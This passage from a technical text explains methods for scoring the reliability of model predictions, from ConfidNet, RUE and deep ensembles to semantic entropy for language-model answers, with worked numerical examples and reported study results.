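One way around the shortage is to learn a number instead of a right-or-wrong label. ConfidNet, which Corbière and colleagues introduced in 2019, is an additional network that uses a trained classifier's internal features and learns to estimate the probability the classifier gave to the *true* class. Suppose the classifier gives 0.6 to "dog", 0.3 to "cat" and 0.1 to "horse". The target is 0.6 if the animal is a dog and 0.3 if it is a cat. A true-class probability above 0.5 means the classifier was right, since no other class can have a higher probability.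 Every training case therefore provides a graded target, including those the classifier got right.

This target can never exceed the maximum softmax probability, so it can correct an overconfident classifier but not an underconfident one. Xiong and colleagues criticise ConfidNet for assuming that the classifier is always overconfident, which they note is often untrue.

NeighborAgg combines the classifier's probabilities with the case's similarity to nearby training cases. For each class, it finds the K nearest training cases and converts each distance into a similarity, exp(−distance). With three classes and K = 3, this gives nine similarities and three probabilities. A small network trained on separate validation data turns these twelve numbers into a new probability for each class. The score is the new probability of the class that the classifier predicted. NeighborAgg can raise confidence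 as well as lower it, and in one illustration a confidence of 0.4 becomes a score of 0.6.

The similarities also preserve the scale of the distances, which the trust score loses. Distances of 1 and 1.1 become 0.37 and 0.33, while distances of 100 and 110 both become practically 0. Whether the network gives such remote cases a low score depends on whether its training data included any. Xiong and colleagues report an average gain of 2% in AUROC on tabular data. NeighborAgg is in effect a second classifier that takes the first one's answer as an input, so an auditor should check whether its predictions are more accurate than the first one's before using it only as a warning system.

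A second model can also help identify unreliable predictions without being trained on past errors. *Toward Clinically Useful AI* describes an unreliability score for a widely used heart-disease risk model. The score is based on an alternative risk model built from the same data. In the 1% of patients with the highest unreliability, the original model did little better than random guessing, but it remained accurate for the rest. The warning is useful, but it would cover only 10 cases in an audit of 1,000.

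### RelAI

Nicora and colleagues combined the density and local fit criteria and tested the combination on predictions of death in intensive care. Their method needs the training data every time it judges a new case, which is a problem when a hospital cannot share patient records. *RelAI* (Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) replaces the training data with two models that a hospital can share.

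To measure density, RelAI uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder is trained on the classifier's training data, so it reconstructs inputs less accurately when they differ from that data. RelAI averages the squared differences between the input and its reconstruction, and labels the prediction unreliable if the average is above a threshold.

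For local fit, RelAI trains a proxy model in four steps:

1. Add random noise to the training cases to create many synthetic points.
2. Set a minimum accuracy.
3. For each synthetic point, find the k nearest training cases and label the point "reliable" if the classifier's accuracy on them reaches the minimum.
4. Train the proxy to predict these labels from the inputs.

The synthetic points give the proxy plenty of examples but no new information about errors, since all their labels come from the same training cases. The proxy therefore has the same weakness as the temperature forecasting rule when a model has nearly memorised its training data.

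The detailed results come from a 2024 preprint by Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues, *Evaluation of Predictive Reliability to Foster Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They trained a random forest on 800 artificial cases with two features and two partly overlapping classes. The test data also included 1,200 cases from a region away from the training data. They set the minimum local accuracy to 0.85 with five neighbours, so the model had to classify all five correctly, because four out of five is only 0.80.

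The density check flagged 938 of the 1,200 shifted cases (78%). The cases it missed lay near training cases. The proxy flagged the region where the two classes overlapped. The table gives the random forest's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes.

| Method | Accepted predictions | Flagged predictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder and proxy model | 0.856 | 0.682 | 0.174 |
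| Uncertainty-based method | 0.769 | 0.710 | 0.059 |
| The group's earlier method | 0.782 | 0.730 | 0.052 |

The new method separated good from bad predictions best. However, the three methods may have accepted different shares of the cases, and a method can raise its accuracy on accepted cases by accepting fewer of them.

The second test applied only the density check, to patients with multiple sclerosis. Peracchio and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether a patient's disability would worsen, using 193 patients whose diagnosis had taken no more than 500 days. Of the 202 test patients, 165 had waited longer. Neither the forest nor the autoencoder received the length of this delay, so the autoencoder could detect the shift only through other features.

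The check flagged 140 of the 202 patients. Their median delay was 1,476 days, compared with 870 days for the 62 it accepted, and the forest did better on the accepted patients. The check does not detect shifted patients very well by Peracchio and colleagues' own figures, although they take these results as proof that it does. Three quarters of the accepted patients had delays of at least 563 days, so at least 46 of the 62 belonged to the shifted group, who had waited longer than 500 days. The check therefore accepted at most 16 of the 37 patients outside that group. It flagged at least 21 of those 37, or 57%, but at most 72% of the shifted group.

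The way they set the threshold probably explains many of these false alarms. They trained the autoencoder for 10,000 passes over the 193 patients and set the threshold at the largest reconstruction error among those same patients. An autoencoder usually reconstructs new patients less well than those it was trained on, even if both come from the same source. In the artificial test, they had set the threshold on separate validation cases so that it would flag only about 2% of ordinary inputs.

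The check also flagged some groups more often than others. It accepted predictions for 46% of patients from towns, but only 14% from rural areas and 10% from cities. A clinic that withheld the flagged predictions would give no prediction to most of its rural and city patients.

### Estimating the size of an error

When predictions are numbers, every labelled case shows how far off the prediction was, so the shortage of errors is less severe. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* uses such errors to train a risk model. The paper's data are 2,604 published scores of 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks, or 23% of the possible combinations. The main predictor estimates the missing scores from a pattern with two underlying factors, and the risk model estimates the size of the error in each estimate.

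Eight of the risk model's sixteen features measure how much the predictions of other plausible predictors differ for the same score. Three of these predictors are versions of the main method with different settings, and twelve are different methods. Each group has four features: the standard deviation of its predictions, their median absolute deviation, the width of their middle 80%, and the distance between their median and the main prediction.

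The other eight describe how much evidence supports the prediction:

- for the AI model, the number of known scores and their median
- for the benchmark, the number of known scores, their median and their standard deviation
- for the AI model most correlated with this one, the strength of the correlation and the number of benchmarks they share
- for the most correlated benchmark, the strength of the correlation

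Yuchen Zeng and Dimitris Papailiopoulos tested the risk model by hiding known scores, predicting them and ranking the predictions by estimated risk. Accepting fewer predictions considerably lowered the median absolute error.

| Acceptance rate | Median absolute error, in points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.6 |
| 60% | 3.10 |
| 40% | 2.51 |
| 20% | 1.83 |

Repeated runs of the same benchmark can differ by 1 to 3 points, so an error of 1.83 is small. But 1.83 is the median, so half of the accepted predictions had larger errors. At an acceptance rate of 20%, the combined features also beat either set of eight features alone.

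Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested which kinds of similarity matter. Predictions got worse when they removed all benchmarks strongly correlated with the target, but removing all benchmarks on the same topic, such as mathematics, had no detectable effect. Similarity in scores was therefore a better guide than a shared topic. But a correlation can mislead when it is based on few cases. One benchmark of professional tasks and another of web searching had a correlation of 0.99, but only five AI models had scores on both, and the strongest of those models tended to do best on everything.

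The risk model was tested on scores hidden within a single snapshot from May 2026. Predicting a newly released model's scores from those of older models is harder. In a separate test on 27 newly released models, the median error was 9.20 points when one of the new model's scores was known and 4.83 when five were known.

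## Scores from refitting the model on other data

A prediction deserves less trust if a slightly different training set would have changed it. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, tests this directly. The auditor draws n cases at random from a training set of n cases, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some cases then appear several times in the new sample, and others (about 37% of a large set) don't appear at all. She trains a new model on the sample, records its prediction for the input in question, and repeats the process perhaps 100 times. The standard deviation of these predictions is an uncertainty score.

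The bootstrap works for almost any kind of model, but the auditor needs the training data, the training code and 100 times the computing time used to train the original model. Methods that need less computing time either approximate the refits or use fewer of them.

### One step instead of a refit

Schulam and Saria designed resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE) in 2019 to imitate the bootstrap with a single trained model. A bootstrap sample amounts to a set of weights, where w_i is the number of times that case i appears in the sample. In the original training set, every weight is 1. Training on the sample means finding the parameters θ that minimise

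J(θ; w) = w₁ℓ₁(θ) + … + w_nℓ_n(θ) + R(θ),

where ℓ_i is the loss on case i and R is a penalty, for instance on large parameters.

RUE replaces this minimisation with one Newton step, which uses first and second derivatives to estimate where the new minimum lies. Let θ̂ be the trained parameters and g_i the gradient of the loss on case i at θ̂. Changing the weights from 1 to w_i changes the gradient of the total loss by Σ(w_i − 1)g_i. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, describes how this gradient changes as the parameters move. The move that cancels the change gives the new parameters:

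θ* = θ̂ − H⁻¹ Σ(w_i − 1)g_i

The auditor draws many sets of random weights, computes θ* for each, and predicts with each θ*. The standard deviation of these predictions is the RUE score. She has to compute the products H⁻¹g_i only once, so further sets of weights take little extra computation. If H has no inverse, which can happen when training stopped short of a minimum, she first adds a constant λ to its diagonal, a step called damping.

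### Three points and a line

Suppose the model is y = ax and the training points are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 4). Least squares gives the slope (1 + 4 + 12)/(1 + 4 + 9) = 17/14, or about 1.21. With the loss ½(y − ax)² summed over the points, the Hessian is 14, and the gradients at the three points are 3/14, 12/14 and −15/14.

One bootstrap sample leaves out the first point and includes the second once and the third twice. The weights are 0, 1 and 2, so the gradient changes by −3/14 − 15/14 = −18/14. RUE's new slope is 17/14 + 18/(14 × 14), or about 1.31. Refitting on this sample gives 28/22, or about 1.27. The Newton step goes in the right direction but too far, because it uses the curvature of the original sample (14) instead of the new one (22).

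There are only 27 equally likely ways to draw three points, so we can go through them all. The standard deviation of the prediction across these samples is as follows.

| Input | Prediction | RUE | Actual refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 2.4 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| x = 10 | 12.1 | 0.99 | 1.21 |

RUE comes reasonably close to the bootstrap, even with three points. But if the true value stays at 4 for every x above 3, the error at x = 10 is 8.1, about eight times the RUE score. Actual refits wouldn't have helped much, because each one still extends a straight line to x = 10. All 27 slopes lie between 1 and 4/3, and all 27 predictions for x = 10 lie between 10 and 13.3.

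More data of the same kind weakens the warning. If the training set contained each of the three points 100 times, the score at x = 10 would fall to 0.10, but the error would still be 8.1. Refitting measures the uncertainty that remains within a chosen form of model, so it cannot show that the form is wrong.

### Squared residuals weighted by similarity

Schulam and Saria show that RUE combines the density and local fit criteria. Let d(x) be the derivatives of the prediction at x with respect to the parameters. For small changes in the parameters, the prediction at x changes by about

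−Σ(w_i − 1) · d(x)ᵀH⁻¹g_i.

For squared error and several other common losses, the chain rule gives g_i = r_i d(x_i), where r_i is the residual, the predicted minus the actual value for case i. Each bootstrap weight has a variance of 1 − 1/n, and any two have a covariance of −1/n. Schulam and Saria treat the weights of a large training set as independent with variance 1, so the variance of the sum is a sum of squares:

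σ²(x) ≈ Σ r_i² k(x, x_i), where k(x, x_i) = [d(x)ᵀH⁻¹d(x_i)]²

The function k acts as a measure of similarity between the new input and each training case. For the line through three points, k(x, x_i) is (x · x_i/14)², and the sums work out like this:

| Training point | Squared residual | Similarity to x = 2 | Product | Similarity to x = 10 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
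| (2, 2) | 0.184 | 0.082 | 0.015 | 2.04 | 0.37 |
| (3, 4) | 0.128 | 0.184 | 0.023 | 4.59 | 0.59 |
| Sum | | | 0.039 | | 0.98 |

The square roots of the two sums are the scores of 0.20 and 0.99. (Treating the weights as independent makes no difference here, because the three gradients add up to zero.)

Large errors on similar cases raise the score, which is how it captures the local fit criterion. It captures the density criterion through the Hessian, because more data usually increases the curvature and so makes H⁻¹ smaller. Two inputs count as similar here if their predictions depend on the same parameters in the same way, however far apart the inputs are. For example, the input x = 2 is more similar to the training point at 3 than to the one at 2, and x = 10 is more similar to all three training points than x = 2 is. This definition lets RUE adapt to what a network has learned, unlike the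 ordinary distances that the trust score often uses. However, high similarity is not evidence that an input lies near the training data.

The Laplace approximation, a Bayesian method that David MacKay applied to neural networks in 1992, uses the same Hessian but not the residuals. It treats the training set as fixed and uses a normal distribution with covariance H⁻¹ to approximate how plausible different parameter values are given that data. The variance of the prediction is then about d(x)ᵀH⁻¹d(x).

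In the example this is x²/14, so the standard deviation is 0.53 at x = 2 and 2.67 at x = 10. The formula doesn't use the y-values, so the Laplace score would be the same if the points lay exactly on a line, whereas RUE's would be zero. Multiplying the Laplace variance by the average squared residual corrects its overall level but still doesn't distinguish regions where the model fits well from regions where it fits badly.

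RUE's formula is close to the sandwich estimator, which statisticians use because it remains valid when the model is misspecified. "Valid" here means only that the formula gives roughly the right spread for the fitted slope even if the true relationship isn't a line. It doesn't bring the prediction at x = 10 any closer to 4.

### How well RUE found errors

Schulam and Saria tested RUE on eight standard regression data sets, randomly splitting each into training and test data twenty times. Every model was a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. On the larger data sets they trained it on only about 600 cases, because uncertainty scores matter most when data are scarce. They compared RUE with the Laplace approximation, an estimate of how densely the training inputs lie around the new input, and a first-order bootstrap that takes one small gradient step on each bootstrap sample and needs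 no Hessian.

RUE detected errors better than the other three scores on most data sets and at most error tolerances, but on the power plant data none of the four did much better than chance.

They also turned the scores into probability distributions. For each prediction, they used a normal distribution centred on the predicted value, whose variance was the RUE variance plus the noise variance estimated from the training residuals. The table gives the average negative log likelihood (lower is better) of the true values on five of the data sets. Deep ensembles are sets of networks trained from different random starting points.

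| Data set | RUE | Laplace | First-order bootstrap | Deep ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 2.54 | 4.12 | 2.55 | 2.39 |
| Energy | 2.27 | 3.66 | 2.32 | 1.40 |
| Power plant | 2.88 | 4.51 | 2.90 | 2.78 |
| Wine | 1.01 | 1.47 | 1.01 | 0.93 |
| Yacht | 3.02 | 3.88 | 2.99 | 1.18 |

On the yacht data, the gap of 1.84 means that deep ensembles gave the true values, on geometric average, about six times as much probability density (e^1.84 ≈ 6.3). Part of the gap may come from better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates. Schulam and Saria copied the figures for deep ensembles from a 2017 paper and kept their own network's settings fixed across all data sets.

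In the power plant row, RUE comes close to deep ensembles on likelihood, although its score barely separates large errors from small ones. The noise term, which is the same for every input, can produce a respectable likelihood by itself. A good average likelihood is therefore not evidence that a score can identify which predictions are wrong.

### The Hessian of a large network

A model with d parameters has a Hessian with d² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of d³ operations. For a network with 13 inputs and 50 hidden units, d is 751 and the matrix has about 564,000 entries, which a laptop can handle. For a network with 10 million parameters, the matrix would have 10¹⁴ entries and fill 400 terabytes at four bytes each. Schulam and Saria suggested workarounds, such as computing products with the Hessian without storing it or keeping the gradients of only some of the training cases,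 but left testing them to later work.

The term d(x)ᵀH⁻¹g_i is an influence function, an estimate of how the prediction at x would change if training case i counted for slightly less. RUE adds up many of these estimates, so it can only be as good as they are. Their derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it, but the loss of a deep network has many minima, and developers often stop training before reaching one.

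Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that much of the trouble critics have found with influence functions in deep networks comes from inaccurate calculation. One common shortcut, EKFAC, treats the layers as independent. It is fast, but extra computing cannot remove its errors. Iterative methods can in principle reach the exact answer, but may need thousands of steps and are hard to tune. Wang and colleagues' method, ASTRA, uses EKFAC to speed up the iterations, and usually converged in fewer than 200.

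To test influence functions, researchers drew 100 random halves of each training set, retrained the network on each half with several random seeds, and checked whether the functions predicted which halves would raise or lower the model's performance on a given test case. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results was around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when they averaged the influence estimates from several networks. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the averaged ASTRA estimates reached a correlation of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EKFAC.

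A correlation of 0.6 is a clear improvement but leaves much of the effect of retraining unexplained. An audit also needs a somewhat different quantity. A reliability score has to rank test cases by how much their predictions vary, whereas Wang and colleagues ranked training sets for one test case at a time.

The analysis by Wang and colleagues also suggests a problem with damping. Some combinations of parameters have low curvature, meaning the training data barely determine them. When Wang and colleagues removed these combinations from the calculation, the influence estimates became much worse. Damping shrinks the Newton step most along these same combinations. Schulam and Saria added enough damping to raise every eigenvalue of the Hessian to at least 1, so their score may be too low for inputs whose predictions depend on these combinations.

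Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian. They start from the trained parameters and take many small random steps around them, with a pull back towards the starting point. At each step they record the loss on the training cases and on the test case. A training case's influence on the test case is minus the covariance of their losses, so the influence is strong if the two losses tend to rise and fall together. The method works for any differentiable network, including language models with billions of parameters, and they report that it predicts the results of retraining as well as the best classical approximations. However, the result depends on how far the steps may move from the trained parameters, and they acknowledge that there is not yet a rigorous rule for choosing this.

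Even perfect influence functions would miss some of the variation between training runs, because runs also differ in their random starting values and in the order of the data, not only in which cases they include. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested a method close to RUE on a small network for handwritten digits. They used influence functions in its last two layers to approximate 100 bootstrap models, and compared the resulting uncertainty with that from Monte Carlo dropout. The two were correlated, but the influence-based estimates were about ten times smaller. They suspect this is because a single trained network contains no trace of the randomness of training. Monte Carlo dropout is itself an approximation, so the comparison doesn't show which estimate is right.

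Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training to prevent overfitting. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on during prediction, so that each run uses a different random part of the network. The auditor averages the softmax probabilities over many runs and takes the largest average as the reliability score. This needs no retraining, but it works only for networks that already contain dropout.

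### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of models with the same architecture, all trained on the same data but with different random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the data. Its prediction is the average of the models' probabilities. The method became popular after a 2017 paper by Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, mainly because it worked well. Jain and Bates tried to explain why it does.

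One measure of disagreement between the networks is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Suppose one network gives two classes the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 for each class, which has an entropy of 0.69. Each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.33, so the disagreement is about 0.37. If both networks had given 0.5 and 0.5, the disagreement would be zero.

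The difference matters if the auditor wants to know whether more training data would help. It doesn't help her find errors, because a prediction at 0.5 is as likely to be wrong as right in both cases. To find errors, she should use the largest *averaged* probability, which is 0.5 in both.

Jain and Bates prove that, for large training sets, a bootstrap version of this disagreement approaches the Bayesian quantity it is meant to estimate. With two classes, both are roughly the variance of the predicted probability divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. A standard deviation of 0.05 therefore gives a value about five times as large at p = 0.95 as at p = 0.5. The proof assumes that the model can represent the truth and that the data determine its parameters uniquely. They concede that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

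Their experiments split the bootstrap disagreement into a part due to random seeds and a part due to resampling the data. For most tasks they made ten resampled versions of the training set by giving every case a random nonzero weight, and trained ten networks on each version. They also trained an ordinary deep ensemble on the original data.

| Task | Resampling part relative to seed part | Deep ensemble relative to seed part |
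|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Skin lesion images | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 |

In all four tasks, the random seed mattered more than the choice of data, and a deep ensemble captured most of the seed's effect. The true effect of resampling is probably smaller than measured, because an average over only ten networks is somewhat random and some of that randomness is counted as an effect of resampling. Even if resampling had no effect, the first column would show roughly 0.1 for ensembles of ten and 0.25 for the ensembles of four that Jain and Bates used on ImageNet. If these results are typical, RUE misses most of the uncertainty in large networks, because it estimates only the part that comes from the choice of data.

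### Disagreement between checkpoints

Training ten networks still takes ten times as much computation as training one. Developers often save checkpoints, which are copies of the network at intermediate stages of training. An auditor who has these checkpoints can compare their predictions without training more networks.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) proposes an uncertainty score based on how often the checkpoints disagree with the final network. If there are T checkpoints, a disagreement at checkpoint t adds (t/T)^k to the score, so late disagreements count more. Suppose T = 10 and k = 2. An input on which only checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 disagree with the final label scores 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14. An input on which only checkpoint 8 disagrees scores 0.64. For numerical predictions, the score uses the distance between the checkpoint's prediction and the final one instead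 of whether they disagree.

The score uses weights because networks learn easy cases early and then stop changing the labels they predict for them. Rabanser found that predictions on correctly classified test images settled as those on training images did, while predictions on misclassified images kept changing until late in training. The score also responds to noise in the outcome, because where two classes are about equally likely, even a small shift in the boundary between them changes the predicted label.

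On four collections of photographs, the checkpoint score gave higher accuracy at the same acceptance rate than the maximum softmax probability. It also beat a method that changes the training loss, and did about as well as a deep ensemble of ten networks. Applying it to every member of an ensemble and averaging the results did best. Using 25 to 50 checkpoints worked well at all acceptance rates, and 10 were enough when the system withheld no more than 30 to 50% of its predictions.

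However, all checkpoints come from one training run and tend to stay near one solution, whereas the members of an ensemble can reach very different ones. Rabanser warns that very large networks, or training schedules that settle quickly, may produce nearly identical checkpoints. Many inputs will then score exactly 0, so the score can't rank them.

### How far one patient's risk can move

Someone who acts on a prediction often needs to know whether a refit would change the decision. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, from March 2026, gives two measures for this. The first is the width of the interval that contains the middle 95% of a patient's risk estimates across 100 retrainings. The second is the flip rate, the share of pairs of retrained models whose risk estimates for that patient fall on opposite sides of the treatment threshold.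 With 100 models, the flip rate is highest, at about 0.5, when the models split evenly.

The table shows both for simulated patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, just below the threshold of about 0.53.

| Model | Training cases | Width, new data | Width, new seed only | Flip rate, new data | Flip rate, new seed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 500 | 0.260 | 0 | 0.304 | 0 |
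| Two-layer network | 500 | 0.491 | 0.137 | 0.398 | 0.062 |
| Logistic regression | 5,000 | 0.081 | 0 | 0.104 | 0 |
| Two-layer network | 5,000 | 0.154 | 0.093 | 0.155 | 0.069 |

The models were almost equally good by the usual measures. With 500 training cases and resampled data, the logistic regression was right 73.4% of the time and the network 73.0%. With 5,000, both were right 74.1% of the time, but the network's estimates for the same patient varied nearly twice as much as the regression's. The simulation favours logistic regression because it generated the outcomes from a logistic model. Where the true relationship is more complicated, a network's accuracy might justify its extra instability.

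The paper describes the effect of the seed as comparable to that of new data, but in its own figures for 500 cases the width is 0.137 for the seed and 0.491 for new data. With 5,000 cases the two widths are much closer, because the effect of new data is far smaller and that of the seed only slightly smaller. This may partly explain why the results differ from those of Jain and Bates, most of whose training sets were much larger. In their results, too, resampling mattered most for the smallest data set, the 900 skin lesion images.

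Some of the wide intervals hardly affected the treatment decision. For simulated patients with a true risk between 0.2 and 0.3, the network's interval was 0.411 wide with 500 training cases, but only 2.2% of pairs of models disagreed about treatment. The same pattern appeared in real data on deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, where the death rate and the treatment threshold were both about 7%. The networks' estimates varied most for high-risk patients, but most of these patients were far enough above the threshold that the decision stayed the same. An auditor should report the flip rate at the threshold clinicians actually use, next to the width of the interval.

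### Checking whether refits add anything

An auditor can try refits on labelled cases before running them on every new input, to see whether disagreement finds errors missed by a score that takes less computation. Suppose she trains ten new versions of the classifier from the running example and applies them to the 1,000 audit cases. In the low band, which has 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the ten versions disagree with one another on 35 of the wrong answers and 15 of the right ones. The error rate is 70% where they disagree and 30% where they agree, so the refits add a good deal of information to the original score.

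In the high band, the ten versions disagree on only 20 of the 600 cases, and 4 of these are errors. Disagreement is a useful warning here, because the error rate among those cases is 20%, compared with 2% for the whole band. But the band contains 12 errors, and all ten versions agree on the other 8. If they agree on the original wrong label, more refits of the same kind are unlikely to help. Those errors could come from noise in the outcome, a measurement missing from the data, or a form of model that is wrong in the same way every time. To find errors of the last kind, the auditor has to change the model itself, as Barreñada and colleagues did when they built their ovarian tumour models in 594 different ways.

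## Scores for the answers of language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. An auditor could apply the softmax scores to each token, treating it as a prediction with many thousands of classes. However, users want to know whether the answer is true, and the probability of a sentence depends on its wording as well as its truth.

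### Wording, length and grading

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France would write "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 30% of the time and "France's capital is Paris" 20% of the time. It always gives the same answer, but no single wording has a probability above 0.5. Longer answers also tend to get lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 40-token answer 0.015. Auditors often average the logs of the token probabilities to remove this effect. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) also did this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but they concede that the practice has little theoretical justification.

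If the model has to choose a lettered option, every answer is a single token, so different wordings of the same answer no longer split its probability. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models with up to 52 billion parameters this way. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The researchers would not have expected this if the model couldn't see the options, since the probability would be split between answers like "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Replacing just one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

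When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning usually settles the answer, so the answer's tokens get high probabilities even if the reasoning was wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested the average probability of the answer's tokens as a score on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after it was trained to reason. The score's AUROC was only 0.52 on mathematics problems but 0.72 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs.

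An audit also needs a way to decide which answers are right. Comparing strings takes little computation, but it marks "Washington" as wrong if the reference answer is "George Washington". Many researchers therefore use another language model as the grader, although it also makes mistakes. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested graders on claims about his own life, where he knew the truth. The best graders identified known false claims with an F1 score of 0.93, which combines the share of flagged claims that are false with the share of false claims that are flagged. This is a good result, but the test covered only one person's biography.

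A few grading mistakes can badly distort an audit when the model is rarely wrong. Suppose the 1,000 audit cases were answers from a language model, 900 right and 100 wrong, and the grader mislabelled 5% of each group, regardless of the answers' reliability scores. It would mark 45 right answers as wrong and 5 wrong answers as right. Nearly a third of the 140 answers marked wrong would then be right, and the score's measured AUROC would be 0.72 instead of 0.83.

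Grading mistakes that depend on an answer's length are worse, because they can also make a reliability score look better than it is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, warn that model graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. If the reliability score also tends to be higher for long answers, these mistakes will count in its favor. An auditor can check for this by grading a sample by hand and computing the AUROC separately for short and long answers.

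### Stated confidence

The easiest score to obtain is the model's stated confidence. The auditor asks for an answer and the probability that it is right, which works even for systems that return only text. However, the model generates this number the same way as the rest of its text, so, like a softmax probability, it is not guaranteed to be calibrated.

Damani and colleagues found that, before any further training, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers on HotpotQA little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54. The model was right 40% of the time, and its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 53 percentage points.

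Larger models have been badly overconfident too, at least on hard questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions that was created because top models had nearly perfect scores on many older tests. Around mid-2025, no model on its leaderboard got 30% right, and most had calibration errors above 70%. For example, a model with 20% accuracy and an average confidence of 92% would have an error of 72 points. The gap is probably smaller on everyday questions, where the same confidence would more often be justified.

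Kalai and colleagues object to using calibration error as a measure of hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. A model that always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if it is always wrong and 100% if it is always right. The always-wrong model's warnings are accurate, but many users ignore such warnings, so it may be better to withhold its answers.

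### Asking the model whether its answer is true

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had a model write an answer, then showed it the question and answer again and asked whether the answer was true or false. The score, P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to "true". This avoids the wording problem because there are only two possible replies. Unlike a stated confidence, P(True) also doesn't depend on which round numbers the model tends to write, but the auditor needs access to the token probabilities.

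In tests on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, story completion and programming, P(True) distinguished right from wrong answers, and it worked better in larger models. It was well calibrated when the prompt included solved examples of the task, and less so without them. Adding more examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model several of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped. However, models tended to overestimate how plausible their own answers were.

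Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of P(True) that used both the solved examples and the alternative answers, on models available in 2023 and 2024. Its average AUROC was 0.698. The method seemed to improve with model size, so they suggested it might become more competitive in very capable models.

### Semantic entropy

A model that has no basis for an answer often gives a different one each time. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C (right) on some runs and KRAS G12D (wrong) on others. They call such wrong and arbitrary answers confabulations. Semantic entropy measures how much the *meaning* varies between runs, in three steps:

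1. Sample several answers to the same question, changing only the random seed.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model makes this judgment.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over the groups, −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

If the auditor has no token probabilities, P(c) is the share of answers in group c. Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler version worked about as well.

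Suppose ten answers to the question of when a bridge opened all use different words. Seven mean 1932, two mean 1933 and one means 1936. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. An entropy over the exact wordings would be ln 10, or 2.30, the same as for ten answers that all gave different years.

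Now suppose that the bridge opened in 1931 but all ten answers say 1932. The answers form one group with a share of 1, so the semantic entropy is 0, the lowest possible value. Agreement between samples therefore doesn't reveal a consistent mistake, such as one learned from a common misconception. The same thing happened in the high band when all ten retrained classifiers gave the same wrong label.

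Semantic entropy also has two drawbacks for judging a particular answer. It gives one score per question, so an answer of 1936 gets the same score as an answer of 1932, although only one sample in ten supports 1936. And if the ten answers split evenly between two years, the entropy is 0.69, lower than the 0.80 above, even though the leading answer has less support. The share of samples that agree with the given answer avoids both problems.

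Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, including trivia, biomedicine and mathematics. For each question, they took ten samples and judged a separate answer, generated with little randomness to approximate the model's best guess. The average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and question set was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for an entropy based on wording. The AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The test counted every kind of mistake, including consistent ones. The models received no reference texts, because they made too few errors to study when they had them.

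The grouping step can go wrong. When one answer gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and two gave it as 1 October 1998, the method put the first in a separate group and wrongly flagged a confabulation. A person would probably have accepted either answer, but separating them would have been right if the question had asked for the exact day.

Long answers are even harder to score because some of their claims may be true and others false. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its questions. This score detected false claims better than P(True) overall, though P(True) did slightly better once the system withheld more than 20% of the claims.

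*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the method differently, by generating 25 complete answers to the original prompt and checking whether each one supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The score is the entropy over these three groups. This avoids having to write questions, but the entropy is 0 whether all 25 answers support the claim or all 25 contradict it. An auditor should therefore also look at the share of answers that support the claim.

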